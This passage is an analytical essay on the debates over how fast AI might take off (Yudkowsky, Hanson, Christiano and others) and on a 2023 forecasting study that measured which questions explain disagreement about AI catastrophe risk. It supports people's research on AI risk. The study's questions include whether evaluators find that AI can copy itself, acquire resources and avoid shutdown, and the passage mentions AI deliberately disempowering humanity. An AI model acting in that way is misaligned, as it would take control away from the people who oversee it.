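He did suggest some safeguards for reasoning without tested abstractions. One was to prefer conclusions supported by several separate reasons, so that they survive if one reason fails. This partly answers the distrust of arguments with many steps, which came up again in the 2023 study. Another was the "antiprediction", a forecast that sounds bold only because people give too much weight to a small set of outcomes. For example, when a reporter asked a man about his odds in a new Australian lottery, he said they were fifty-fifty, because he would either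 win or not. Predicting that he won't win requires no special knowledge.

Yudkowsky thought that a takeoff lasting less than a week was a similar case. A 2-gigahertz processor can perform about 10¹⁵ sequential steps in a week and would need more than a century to perform 10¹⁹. The gap between those two numbers is small on a scale that runs from the shortest meaningful time in physics to the age of the universe. So he expected any AI that improved itself explosively to need either less than a week or more than a century.

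He called this a "pretty naive version" of the argument, and it has a serious flaw. Nothing makes every power of ten equally likely for the length of a takeoff, the way a lottery machine makes every combination equally likely. If the AI has to wait for programmers, experiments or chip factories, the takeoff is much more likely to happen on a human timescale. The choice of scale is also an untested abstraction.

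### Predictions in advance

In 2021 Ngo asked what expected utility had successfully predicted. Yudkowsky's forecasts relied on expected utility, the theory that an agent weighs each outcome by how much it wants that outcome and how likely it thinks the outcome is. Ngo said that people easily overrate a theory that elegantly fits what they already know, and that the only reliable protection is to make predictions that could turn out false. He also said that deep theories "tend to shed light in all sorts of unexpected places".

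Yudkowsky answered that a deep theory's predictions usually sound like things everyone already knew. Evolutionary psychology, for example, implies that people will enjoy sex. A sceptic will call that common sense, but if evolution hadn't shaped our minds, we might just as well have enjoyed rolling down hills. He added that there are only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and humans, and people already know what both did. He argued that those who refuse to apply a theory to these examples still make forecasts, using theories they haven't stated. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who tries to work out which way is north and walks on, less confident than he would be with a map.

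Ngo said he wasn't recommending helplessness. He saw the missing predictions as a large warning sign, and he thought Yudkowsky was denying that such signs exist. He also thought people were less lost than Yudkowsky believed, so he wanted to examine the theory that implied they were lost.

In later written comments, reproduced in Shah and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky said Ngo was judging two kinds of idea by one standard. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world, and it led to the discovery of Neptune, while probability theory and calculus are tools for reasoning. He argued that people should have asked Newton how he knew that the planets moved as his equations described, rather than asking him to prove that calculus was powerful by showing what valuable objects it had produced.

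Ngo replied that he first had to know whether the abstraction made sense. He compared hearing Yudkowsky say that something followed from his theory to hearing the investor George Soros say that an event followed from his theory of "reflexivity". A full explanation would have been better evidence, but Yudkowsky found that hard to give, so Ngo asked for predictions to help him tell "crisp abstractions from evocative metaphors".

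Yudkowsky's distinction is sound, but it doesn't exempt the most important part of his argument from empirical testing. Expected utility may be a tool like calculus, but he also claims that a trained AI will come to behave as the theory describes and keep doing so when people try to correct it. That is a claim about the world, so Ngo was entitled to ask for predictions from it. Yudkowsky predicted that a large network trained until it solves many new kinds of problem will tend to weigh outcomes by value and likelihood, and use those weights to divide limited resources between competing plans. Researchers can test this, but many less worrying theories predict the same thing.

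In a later session, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had predicted, between about 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before it became generally intelligent. Yudkowsky answered, "Not especially that come to mind," and added that his model wasn't supposed to provide such forecasts except in rare cases. He credited Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, with something like an advance prediction about GPT-3.

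He also said he had specific ideas about how to build a general AI, but he had a reason to withhold them. Publishing them would make the world more dangerous if they were correct, and no argument based on them would be sound if they were wrong. That may be a responsible policy, but it means nobody else can check the evidence he found most specific, so others have little reason to share the confidence he drew from it.

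### Whether history bears on computer science

The fullest discussion of method took place between 23 September and 2 October 2021, when seven other people joined Yudkowsky and Christiano. Bensinger was puzzled that anyone found it absurd that a little-known line of research could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can reason across fields as people do. In an earlier log he had said that the existence of a powerful, cheap algorithm "is just a fact about the physical world". He now argued that the properties of an AGI depend on computer science and on how minds work, and that the failure of the first steam engine and the first telescope to take over the world is almost no evidence about either. He compared someone who judges AGI by the record of all technology to a customer who walks into a bookshop and worries that most shops don't sell books.

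Shah defended using the record as a starting point. Suppose a random sentence generator produces the claim that Alice, who lives somewhere in the United States, has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. Someone who knows nothing else about her should give this less than a 10% chance, but learning that she runs a haunted house every Halloween should raise that estimate a lot. For a sudden leap to vastly superhuman AI, Shah started at about 5%, and nothing he had learned about AI had moved him far from that.

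Ngo took a position between them. He agreed that steam engines and minds have little in common, but thought history could still show how rarely people make great leaps of insight and how often they overestimate the difference between old and new technology.

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, worried that Bensinger's rule would apply too widely. If ignorance of the relevant science justified giving a sudden leap in AI a probability above 5%, he didn't see how to avoid doing the same for the success of countless start-ups that promise to transform their industries. He called Peter Thiel a phenomenal investor but didn't think any of the ambitious physical technology companies Thiel backed had come close to its original vision.

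Yudkowsky had the reverse worry, that people who expect gradual progress apply the rule only where it works. He said, from his memory of a conversation, that Steve Jobs had failed to find a successor at Apple who was 90% as good as he was, despite billions of possible candidates and almost unlimited money. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who expects every leading AI project to have close rivals should have expected Jobs to have some too. Christiano answered that he forecast technology from past technology and had never claimed that people's abilities were evenly spaced. Shulman added that data on income, wealth and psychological tests already show how thinly people are spread at the top.

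Christiano's reply is reasonable, but it depends on which past cases we group AI with. Christiano grouped future AI with present AI and other technologies, while Yudkowsky grouped it with natural selection and humans. By the end, Soares thought one large difference was factual. In Christiano's view, researchers already have nearly all the basic insights they need, and AI's equivalent of the Wright brothers' first flight was AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Yudkowsky thinks large insights are still missing. Shah had similarly said he might be persuaded if general intelligence differed from neural networks as much as nuclear physics differs from ordinary explosives. So part of the dispute over method would disappear if people agreed on how general intelligence works.

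### A bomb described in 1800

As a historical test, Bensinger asked what a person in 1800 should expect if an alien told them that completely new physics would one day let people build a bomb that could destroy a city. The table compares the two rules on three questions suggested by the discussion.

| Question in 1800 | From the record of earlier technology | From physics | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
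| Will explosives grow gradually until one can destroy a city? | Probably, with perhaps a 5% chance of a sudden jump | Unclear until someone knows how the bomb works | The first atomic bombs were over a thousand times as powerful as the largest conventional ones |
| Will a lone inventor or a large organisation build it? | A large organisation, since important inventions usually take a lot of work | Unclear, because it depends on the materials and engineering | A huge American government project built it |
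| Will the first such bomb destroy the Earth? | Very unlikely, perhaps 5% | Unclear until someone can do the calculation | It didn't |

Relying on the record gives good answers to the second and third questions but fails on the first, which is most like the dispute over a fast takeoff. Shah said he would have raised his 5% estimate if he had heard that the physics was completely new, which would have made the error smaller.

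Nobody in 1800 could have answered any of them confidently from the inside view, because nobody knew that atoms had nuclei. Bensinger accepted this, saying that a clever person might have found some reason to think that the bomb wouldn't destroy the Earth, but "it would be a suspicion, not a confident claim". By the 1940s, physicists could estimate how much energy a bomb would release, and those on the Manhattan Project worked out before the first test that it wouldn't set fire to the atmosphere.

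Causal reasoning was much better than the record once the science existed, and of little use before that. The case therefore counts against near-certainty either way about whether AI will make a sudden leap, except from someone who understands intelligence about as well as those physicists understood fission. Bensinger said he could understand someone who gave Yudkowsky's picture a 25% chance and thought 90% was absurd. He was puzzled by a figure like 5% that rested only on AI research being a fairly efficient market.

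Nuclear weapons are also a case chosen with hindsight, because everyone knows they were an exception. Powered flight, which the participants also discussed, fits the record better. The Wright brothers' aircraft had little effect on the world until an industry had spent decades improving on it.

### What a track record could settle

Christiano hoped that forecasts could help. He expected AI progress to become less jumpy as the field grew, and said that if he was wrong about this, he could legitimately change his mind about "which kinds of epistemic practices work better". The Olympiad bet, which he later lost, was a small test of this kind. But he doubted that such tests would address the main disagreement. He argued that batteries, solar panels and microscopes improve unremarkably nearly every year, and since this didn't constantly surprise Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky had to be making almost the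 same forecasts as everyone else.

A simple calculation shows why this makes the record hard to use. Suppose one technology in twenty makes a sudden jump. One forecaster gives each technology a 5% chance of jumping, and a second gives each 50%. If we score them in bits, as with the Olympiad bet, the first gains about 0.9 bits on the second for each of the nineteen ordinary technologies and loses 3.3 on the exception, so he finishes about 14 bits ahead.

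Nobody in these debates forecasts like the second person. Yudkowsky is closer to a third forecaster, who gives 5% to most technologies and 50% to the few he considers special. The third forecaster's score differs from the first's only on those special cases, and it is better if more than about 22% of them jump. Testing this requires a list of such technologies, written in advance and long enough to rule out luck. Karnofsky's point about Thiel's investments was an informal version of this test.

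*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws attention to the negative side of Yudkowsky's record. It reports its author's impression that at each stage of Yudkowsky's career, his work followed "some dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief about technological trajectories and risks". If that is accurate, it is a good reason not to adopt his probabilities on trust, but a weaker reason to reject his arguments, which other people can examine.

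A record of forecasts can therefore show how good someone is at spotting exceptions, but it can't show directly whether AI is one. Hanson's method is no easier to test on the main question, because the next jump in his growth series would be the kind of event they were arguing about. In 2021, Soares suggested that each side first learn to use the other's model, in the hope that the disagreement would then look different. Yudkowsky and Bensinger had said they couldn't apply the gradual model without making bad predictions about people like Jobs, while Christiano and Karnofsky couldn't apply the other model without making bad predictions about start-ups.

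## An attempt to measure the cruxes with forecasts

Hanson, Ngo, Shah and others had each named the premises they thought mattered most, but none could say how much of the disagreement those premises explained. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure this in 2023. It had already run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, in which the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

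### Recruitment and method

For the follow-up reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues chose eleven sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had stood out for well-argued forecasts and a cooperative manner. For the concerned group, they sought eleven people likely to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They began with names from staff at Open Philanthropy, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Several of these recruits had good public records as forecasters.

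Participants earned an hourly rate for up to ten hours a week, and some chose to work longer. The sceptics' median time was more than twice the concerned group's, partly because they had extra preparation, including a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and three question sessions with specialists.

All participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, that keeps the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. To find cruxes that would be resolved by 2030, participants argued on an online forum, and each had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group. On these calls, they summarised each other's views and suggested questions. Moderators ran about 35 of the calls.

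This produced about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and had participants spend about an hour on each of four more careful forecasts. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the risk if the answer was "yes". The organisers calculated the risk if the answer was "no" from those figures.

### Two measures of a crux

The double-crux method classifies a claim only as a crux or not a crux. Rosenberg and his co-authors wanted to rank questions, so they calculated each question's value of information, which is how much a person expects learning the answer to change their estimate.

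Let U be the event that AI causes a catastrophe and C a "yes" to the candidate question. The size of a change from an old probability p to a new one q is

D(q‖p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is zero if nothing changes, and it grows as q moves away from p. The value of information is the average size of the change, weighted by the chance of each answer:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U given C) ‖ P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C) ‖ P(U)).

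With base-10 logarithms, this formula reproduces the study's worked examples. Many sceptics gave tiny probabilities, and the organisers thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often meant more than one from 15% to 18%, so they preferred a logarithmic measure.

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 20%. The table shows what she could expect to learn from four questions. For her forecasts to be consistent, the two possible estimates in each row must average 20% when weighted by the chance of each answer.

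| Question | Chance of "yes" | Her estimate after "yes" | Her estimate after "no" | Value of information | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss | 50% | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| A shocking but improbable event | 1% | 80% | 19.4% | 0.0037 | 1.7% |
| An uncertain test of how AI behaves | 50% | 30% | 10% | 0.0141 | 6.5% |
| An oracle's answer about the catastrophe itself | 20% | 100% | 0% | 0.2173 | 100% |

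She can't predict the coin toss, but its result has no bearing on her view. The shocking event could raise her estimate by 60 points, but she will almost certainly learn that it didn't happen. The test can change her estimate by only 10 points, yet it is nearly four times as informative as the shocking event, because both results are plausible and either would change her estimate. The last column matters when comparing the two groups, since a person who is already almost certain would learn little even from an oracle.

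The other measure, value of discrimination, is about pairs of people. It asks whether an answer would bring them closer together. If their estimates are a and b, the distance between them is

J(a, b) = D(a‖b) + D(b‖a).

Each term is what one person would gain, under a standard scoring rule for forecasts, by adopting the other's estimate if the other is right. The value of discrimination is the distance now minus the expected distance once they know the answer:

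VOD = J(a, b) − [c × J(a_yes, b_yes) + (1 − c) × J(a_no, b_no)].

Here c is the pair's combined probability of a "yes", calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. They can expect to converge if the result is positive and to move apart if it is negative.

In the study's example, Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would put it at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and at less than 1% if it didn't. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so learning whether it happened would remove over 99% of their disagreement.

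The example works because Alice and Bob disagree about whether the growth will happen. If two people give the question the same odds, they can't expect the answer to bring them closer on this measure. Each person's estimates after a yes and after a no, weighted by those odds, average out to their present estimate, so the average gap between the two people can't be smaller than the present gap. A question can therefore close a large gap only if the two people forecast it very differently.

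### Small changes and separate cruxes

Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of the six attributed this to how policymakers and the public were responding to AI just after GPT-4's release. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered theirs, not counting one who corrected a typing error, but the sceptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

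Adversarial collaborations often have an unclear effect on opinion. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

The organisers asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, so the gap was not mainly about whether a few people would survive in remote places.

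The table shows some of the most informative questions due by 2030. Each cell gives the concerned group's median first and the sceptics' second. The medians in a row can come from different people.

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Estimated risk if "yes" | Share of the maximum value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 20%, 3% | 6%, 0.1% | 2.43%, 0% |
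| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 0.2% | 2.04%, 0% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group agree that a theoretical solution to alignment should work | 5%, 5% | 2%, 0.1% | 1.51%, 0.01% |
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 1% | 1.35%, 0.90% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster gives AI at least a 5% chance of causing extinction | 30%, 5% | 28%, 1% | 0.43%, 1.15% |
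| Top superforecasters give over 90% to a technology capable of causing extinction existing by 2100 | 40%, 20% | 25%, 0.75% | 0%, 0.45% |

Both groups would learn most from a change of mind among people they already trusted. If three of the five alignment researchers (Christiano, Soares, Ngo and Shah, who had all taken part in MIRI's conversations, and Neel Nanda) became much less worried, the median concerned participant would too, while the median sceptic wouldn't change their view. One sceptic, under the alias Gus, wrote, "They seem to think very differently to me." Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants were simply planning to copy their peers. They think participants more likely assumed that if people whose reasoning they trusted had changed their minds, there must be new evidence.

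Apart from these questions about peers, the concerned group wanted to know about alignment, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technology and harmful behaviour by real systems. For example, both groups gave a theoretical solution to alignment a 5% chance, but it would cut the concerned group's estimate from 25% to 2% and leave the sceptics' unchanged.

Six questions had no value for the median person in either group. One was whether American growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. Many participants thought such growth would be neither very surprising nor clearly connected to the risk. Another was whether the US government would require tests before developers release AI systems.

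A larger question about growth, with a later deadline, mattered more to the concerned group. It was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group's median forecast was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%. The highest sceptic forecast was 11.2%, below the lowest concerned forecast of 15%. The question captured 8.93% of the maximum value of information for the concerned group, more than any question due by 2030. But ten participants thought such growth would mean a higher risk, eight thought it would mean a lower risk and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Christiano and Yudkowsky had spent much of an evening in 2021 on whether growth would come before a catastrophe, but even if they had agreed on a forecast, they might have disagreed about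 what the growth meant.

### The question about dangerous capabilities

The question that did most to bring the two groups together was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project would conclude by 31 December 2030 that the most advanced AI could work out effective ways to copy itself, acquire resources effectively, and avoid deactivation in the wild. It was the most convergent question due by 2030 for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The runner-up was the most convergent for seven pairs.

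Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the result with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake, a sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimated risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Estimated risk if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimated risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

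Their combined chance of a "yes" is about 22%. The expected gap is therefore 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than today's 22.7. On the study's logarithmic scale, the answer would remove 5.35% of their disagreement. The published figure of 1.2 points seems to be 5.35% of today's gap.

A "yes" would push Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly more worried at all. They can expect to converge only because a "no" is more likely and would reassure Yael. The expected convergence also depends on giving some weight to Blake's forecast. If we use only Yael's forecast of a 31.5% chance of a "yes", the expected gap stays at 22.7 points.

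The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake to a "yes", going from 0.1% to 1%. But the median sceptic gave a "yes" only a 1% chance, so this increase adds little to the expected convergence. Gus and others had complained that the case for AI risk relied on thought experiments, and the forecasts show that a demonstration would shift their views somewhat.

The concerned group didn't fully agree on what a "yes" would mean. Some thought it would bring dangerous AI closer, while others found it slightly reassuring because evaluators would have caught the behaviour in time for people to respond. A few pairs could therefore expect to disagree more after a "yes". One sceptic, James, thought AI might have the three abilities in a weak form ("Yes, but only barely"), and that finding them would probably lead people to work harder on safeguards.

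Another fairly convergent question, closer to Yudkowsky's idea of a foom, was whether the computing needed to match the best performance on a leading benchmark would fall a hundredfold within one month before 2030. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that economists estimated in 2026, such a fall would take more than four years. Participants doubted that it could happen in a month unless AI had found extraordinary ways to improve itself. In the ten-minute forecasts, the concerned group's median was 15% and the sceptics' was 2%. Nearly everyone agreed that such a fall would be a bad sign, but it would remove only 1.43% of the median pair's disagreement.

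The question about the five alignment researchers was the most divisive. A participant called Riley put the risk at 30%, and would lower that to 15% if the researchers became less worried and raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire put it at 0.0000001% and wouldn't change her estimate either way. Since both thought the researchers would probably stay worried, they could expect to disagree more in 2030 than in 2023.

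### Four possible explanations

The organisers considered four explanations for the disagreement. The first was that the groups hadn't engaged with each other enough. After the 2022 tournament, Scott Alexander had suggested that even a smart person couldn't absorb the arguments in a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions. This time participants spent between 25 and 100 hours on AI alone. In a survey at the end, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists mostly matched. For example, both groups listed the difficulty of killing everyone and the lack of real-world evidence among the sceptics' best arguments.

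Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the first explanation, which seems fair, since a person can list an opponent's arguments without grasping why the opponent finds them convincing, and some participants still thought the other side had misunderstood them. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary also noticed that the sceptics, when summarising the concerned view, left out the first claim on the concerned group's own list, which was that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

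The second explanation was that the two groups had different expectations about the next few years. If this were the source of the disagreement, their estimates should have been similar once the organisers told them to assume a particular event, but mostly they weren't. By the study's measures, any one question explained roughly 5 to 10% of the disagreement. The sceptics' low starting estimates limit how much any question could explain. Someone who starts at 0.1% would contradict themselves by giving more than a 10% chance to news that would raise their estimate above 1%.

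The two groups may also have pictured different events when they read the same question. Someone who expects dangerous AI may imagine a system defying a government that wants it switched off, while a sceptic may imagine one that only technically meets the question's criteria. In that case, their answers partly reflect the disagreement the organisers were trying to explain.

The third explanation, different expectations about the long run, did better. Both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the sceptics put the probability at 90% and the concerned group at 88%). But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three sceptics said never, and some participants didn't consider displacement a bad outcome.

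In interviews and written comments, the sceptics said they expected this delay of centuries because many important tasks would still need people, as with self-driving cars, and because AI would be slower to master the physical world than to master thinking. Their median forecast also included a 20.4% chance that people will develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

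The two groups' forecasts were also closer for a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The concerned group gave a 40% chance to at least one of these outcomes, and the sceptics gave 30%.

| When the first bad outcome occurs | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
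| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in that time | 60% | 70% |

(Medians needn't add up to 100%.) The two groups agreed about a very broad category, but they had different outcomes in mind. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. The sceptics were more pessimistic about a large fall in well-being caused by people misusing AI, giving it a 4% chance while the concerned group gave it 2%. The sceptics also didn't find their own numbers reassuring. Gus wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another sceptic thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance.

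Rosenberg and colleagues name four expectations that separated the groups: how long AI will take to far surpass people in every relevant field, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone will remain hard, and how well society will respond. Each corresponds to a claim in the chain behind a fast takeover. Locality is the only claim in that chain missing from the list, though it did come up. A concerned participant called Stella thought one of the sceptics' best arguments was that many AIs of similar ability, with different interests, might uphold the existing order.

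The last explanation was that the two groups have different views of the world, not just of AI. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what more intelligent species have done to others. Humans, for example, wiped out large mammals on most continents when they arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would survive alongside something smarter than themselves.

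A participant called Teshi said that the sceptics list the things that would have to happen for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while Teshi's side does the same with the things that would have to happen for humanity to survive. If each list has four items and each item has a 50% chance, the sceptics' method puts the risk of extinction at 6% and Teshi's puts it at 94%. Neither list is obviously the right one, so people who agree that the future is very uncertain can still give very different estimates of the risk.

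Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which is again the question of inside and outside views. The evidence for this is weaker than for the differences about the long run, because it comes from what people wrote about AI. Another commenter on the institute's summary pointed out that the concerned group might trust such arguments only on this subject, which would look more like special pleading than a worldview. The institute has said it would like to test whether the same pattern appears in other debates.

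### Small groups and difficult questions

With eleven people on each side, one unusual participant can change a group's median, and few questions ranked clearly better than chance. The organisers also chose people because they disagreed, which is sensible for studying the disagreement but means the medians don't represent superforecasters or AI researchers in general. Open Philanthropy's staff helped recruit the concerned group, and a group recruited without them might have had different cruxes.

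The quick forecasts weren't very stable. The median concerned participant put the risk at 37% if AI caused two deadly incidents, the second worse than the first, when the group spent ten minutes on the question, and at 17% when it spent an hour. The organisers also dropped thirteen forecasts, or 2% of the total, because they were logically inconsistent. Nobody knows whether people can accurately predict what they would believe in 2030 after a hypothetical event, and most research on forecasting skill covers periods of up to two years.

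The wording of the questions was another difficulty. The idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to survive and gain resources was important to both groups, but a question about it had no value for the median person in either group. The question asked for four peer-reviewed examples of AI models with such goals. One participant thought these would be easy to produce, and another said the outcome depended entirely on who was judging. On LessWrong, a reader of the institute's announcement objected that one of the report's criteria for settling a question was much harder to meet than the others and would take a team of human engineers.

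The study also tested its questions one at a time, so participants never said what they would think if several of the events happened together. The best question had a 5% effect, but all the questions combined could still have a large one. The joint effect is hard to guess because many of the events would tend to occur together.

The organisers had hoped to find better cruxes, and invited readers to suggest some. But they argued that a question that could remove most of a large disagreement probably doesn't exist, because people who had such a question "would already disagree less". In the example of Alice and Bob, the two would have to agree almost completely about what the growth would mean, while one thought the growth 44 times as likely as the other did. Such a disagreement is possible, but two people who knew about it could compare their evidence on growth without waiting for 2030.

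### Scoring the earlier forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI progress. On three AI benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and specialists 24.6%. Specialists gave Olympiad gold by 2025 a probability of 8.6%. Superforecasters gave it 2.3%, well below the 8% that Christiano gave in the bet he lost.

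The specialists' advantage in forecasting AI may partly reflect a general tendency to expect fast progress. They were also more optimistic than superforecasters about climate technology, where that optimism made their forecasts less accurate. Their median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million and an actual figure of 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups were also no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned slow trends or improbable events.

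These scores don't show whose estimate of the risk to trust. The institute found almost no correlation between a participant's accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risks. Faster progress would not have changed many sceptics' minds in the 2023 study either. Their median forecast was higher than the concerned group's on AI coding (70% to 65%) and on AI solving new mathematical problems (20% to 10%). Neither question had any value of information for the median sceptic, who expected capable AI but doubted that it would lead to extinction.

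More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and specialists 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Most of the 2023 study's questions also run until 2030, including the one about dangerous capabilities. The 2025 shutdown experiments address only part of that question, because they took place inside a test and the question also requires that AI be able to copy itself and acquire resources in the wild. The median concerned participant expected to put the risk at 22.78% if no evaluator had concluded by the end of 2030 that AI has these capabilities, still more than 200 times the median sceptic's estimate.

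## How far the participants moved, and why so little

The Forecasting Research Institute recorded every participant's estimate before and after its 2023 study, and the two medians barely changed. Nobody recorded the speakers' estimates this way in the earlier debates, so the only evidence of who moved is a few probabilities, some concessions and later statements. It shows that participants came to agree much more about what they were disputing but hardly changed their answers.

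### Hanson and Yudkowsky after 2008

On 18 November 2008, six days after his first post about UberTool, Hanson listed what he thought he and Yudkowsky already agreed on. In the list, reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky, he wrote that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, would more likely than not arrive within a century, and was worth considering at once. He also wrote that some people should work on making it friendly, and that past trends were suggestive, but not strongly so. The two men differed modestly over whether programmers or brain emulation would produce machine intelligence first.

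Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about whether a single hand-coded AI would suddenly rise to overwhelming power. Hanson put the probability below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Yudkowsky neither confirmed nor corrected the 10% figure in his reply, which was printed with the post.

Neither man gave a new figure when they stopped. Hanson said on 7 December that the discussion had taken more time than he planned, and Yudkowsky wrote the next day that he felt burned too and doubted they would finish. On 10 December Hanson reviewed the core of the argument and concluded that "there's just not much there". Yudkowsky answered with a list that repeated his main claims without the reasons for them, because he thought they had to establish what he believed before discussing why.

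Hanson and Yudkowsky were closer on what to do. Hanson said he approved of Yudkowsky working on plans for an all-powerful AI even if the chance of needing them was rather small. He objected only that if enough people overestimated that chance, other important scenarios would get too little attention.

In this first debate, at Jane Street in 2011, only the audience's opinions were counted. Before the debate, 45 people supported Yudkowsky's side and 40 supported Hanson's. Afterwards, 32 supported Yudkowsky's and 33 supported Hanson's. Hanson won by one vote even though his side lost seven supporters, because Yudkowsky's lost thirteen. The larger effect was that twenty fewer people took a side. "You should be undecided," Hanson told them. The moderator called the tally highly unscientific, and Hanson also played down his win. He thought contrarians usually gain ground in debates, as he had in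 an earlier one with the economist Bryan Caplan.

In his closing remarks that evening, Hanson agreed that the scenario might be real and that somebody should be working on it. Yudkowsky said Hanson's case depended on believing that intelligence comes from many small pieces, which people develop in many different places, and that a project with a small lead would still be doing only a tiny fraction of all the thinking that goes into AI. This was close to what Hanson had just said, so by 2011 they could state the question in nearly the same terms.

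Hanson has restated his answer several times since. In February 2013 he granted that AIs' ability to redesign their own minds would be a new factor. But he argued that dozens of factors affecting growth had come and gone over the last few million years, and that growth had sped up suddenly and lastingly only three times. Without some special reason to expect a foom, he concluded, one more factor was unlikely to produce one.

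By May 2022, when he published *Foom Update*, Robin Hanson had accepted that simple designs could do an impressively wide range of tasks. He also argued for waiting to work on AI control, because people have usually worked out how to control a new thing only once they had examples of it. In the year 1000, he said, nobody could have done much useful thinking about how to control cars or international courts.

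Elsewhere, Hanson has treated fear of AI as an example of a general fear of change. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes a post in which he compares it to worries about immigrants, or about letting the young question inherited traditions, and asks readers to show him what he is missing. According to the introduction to the interview *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, he doubts a foom but expects artificial life to conquer the Earth eventually, under rulers who are probably very unlike us. By Yudkowsky's standards, that slower outcome would also be a disaster.

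### The participants of 2021

Yudkowsky sounded more pessimistic in 2021 than he had in 2008. Hanson had said that Yudkowsky put the probability of a sudden takeover by one AI above 10%, and in 2021 Yudkowsky gave less than a 10% chance that some unexpected development would save humanity. These are probabilities of different events, so comparing them doesn't show whether he changed his mind. The success of large neural networks surprised him and changed his mind about the technology, but he kept his conclusion.

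Before the MIRI conversations, Christiano had put the risk from AI at about 10% in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He said this was lower than the estimates of many people who care about the subject, but still enough to justify working on it. If a well-informed effort could cut the risk to 5%, and one more person could contribute a thousandth of that reduction, that person would lower the chance of disaster by one in 20,000, which he considered well worth the effort.

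In June 2022, after Yudkowsky had published a long list of reasons to expect disaster, Christiano responded with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which begins with the agreements. He thought powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that catastrophically risky systems could plausibly exist soon. He thought there might be no strong consensus about the danger until it was already serious, and that even a consensus might lead to a totally unproductive response. He also expected the world to become unrecognisable within years, or possibly months, of AI's first large effects.

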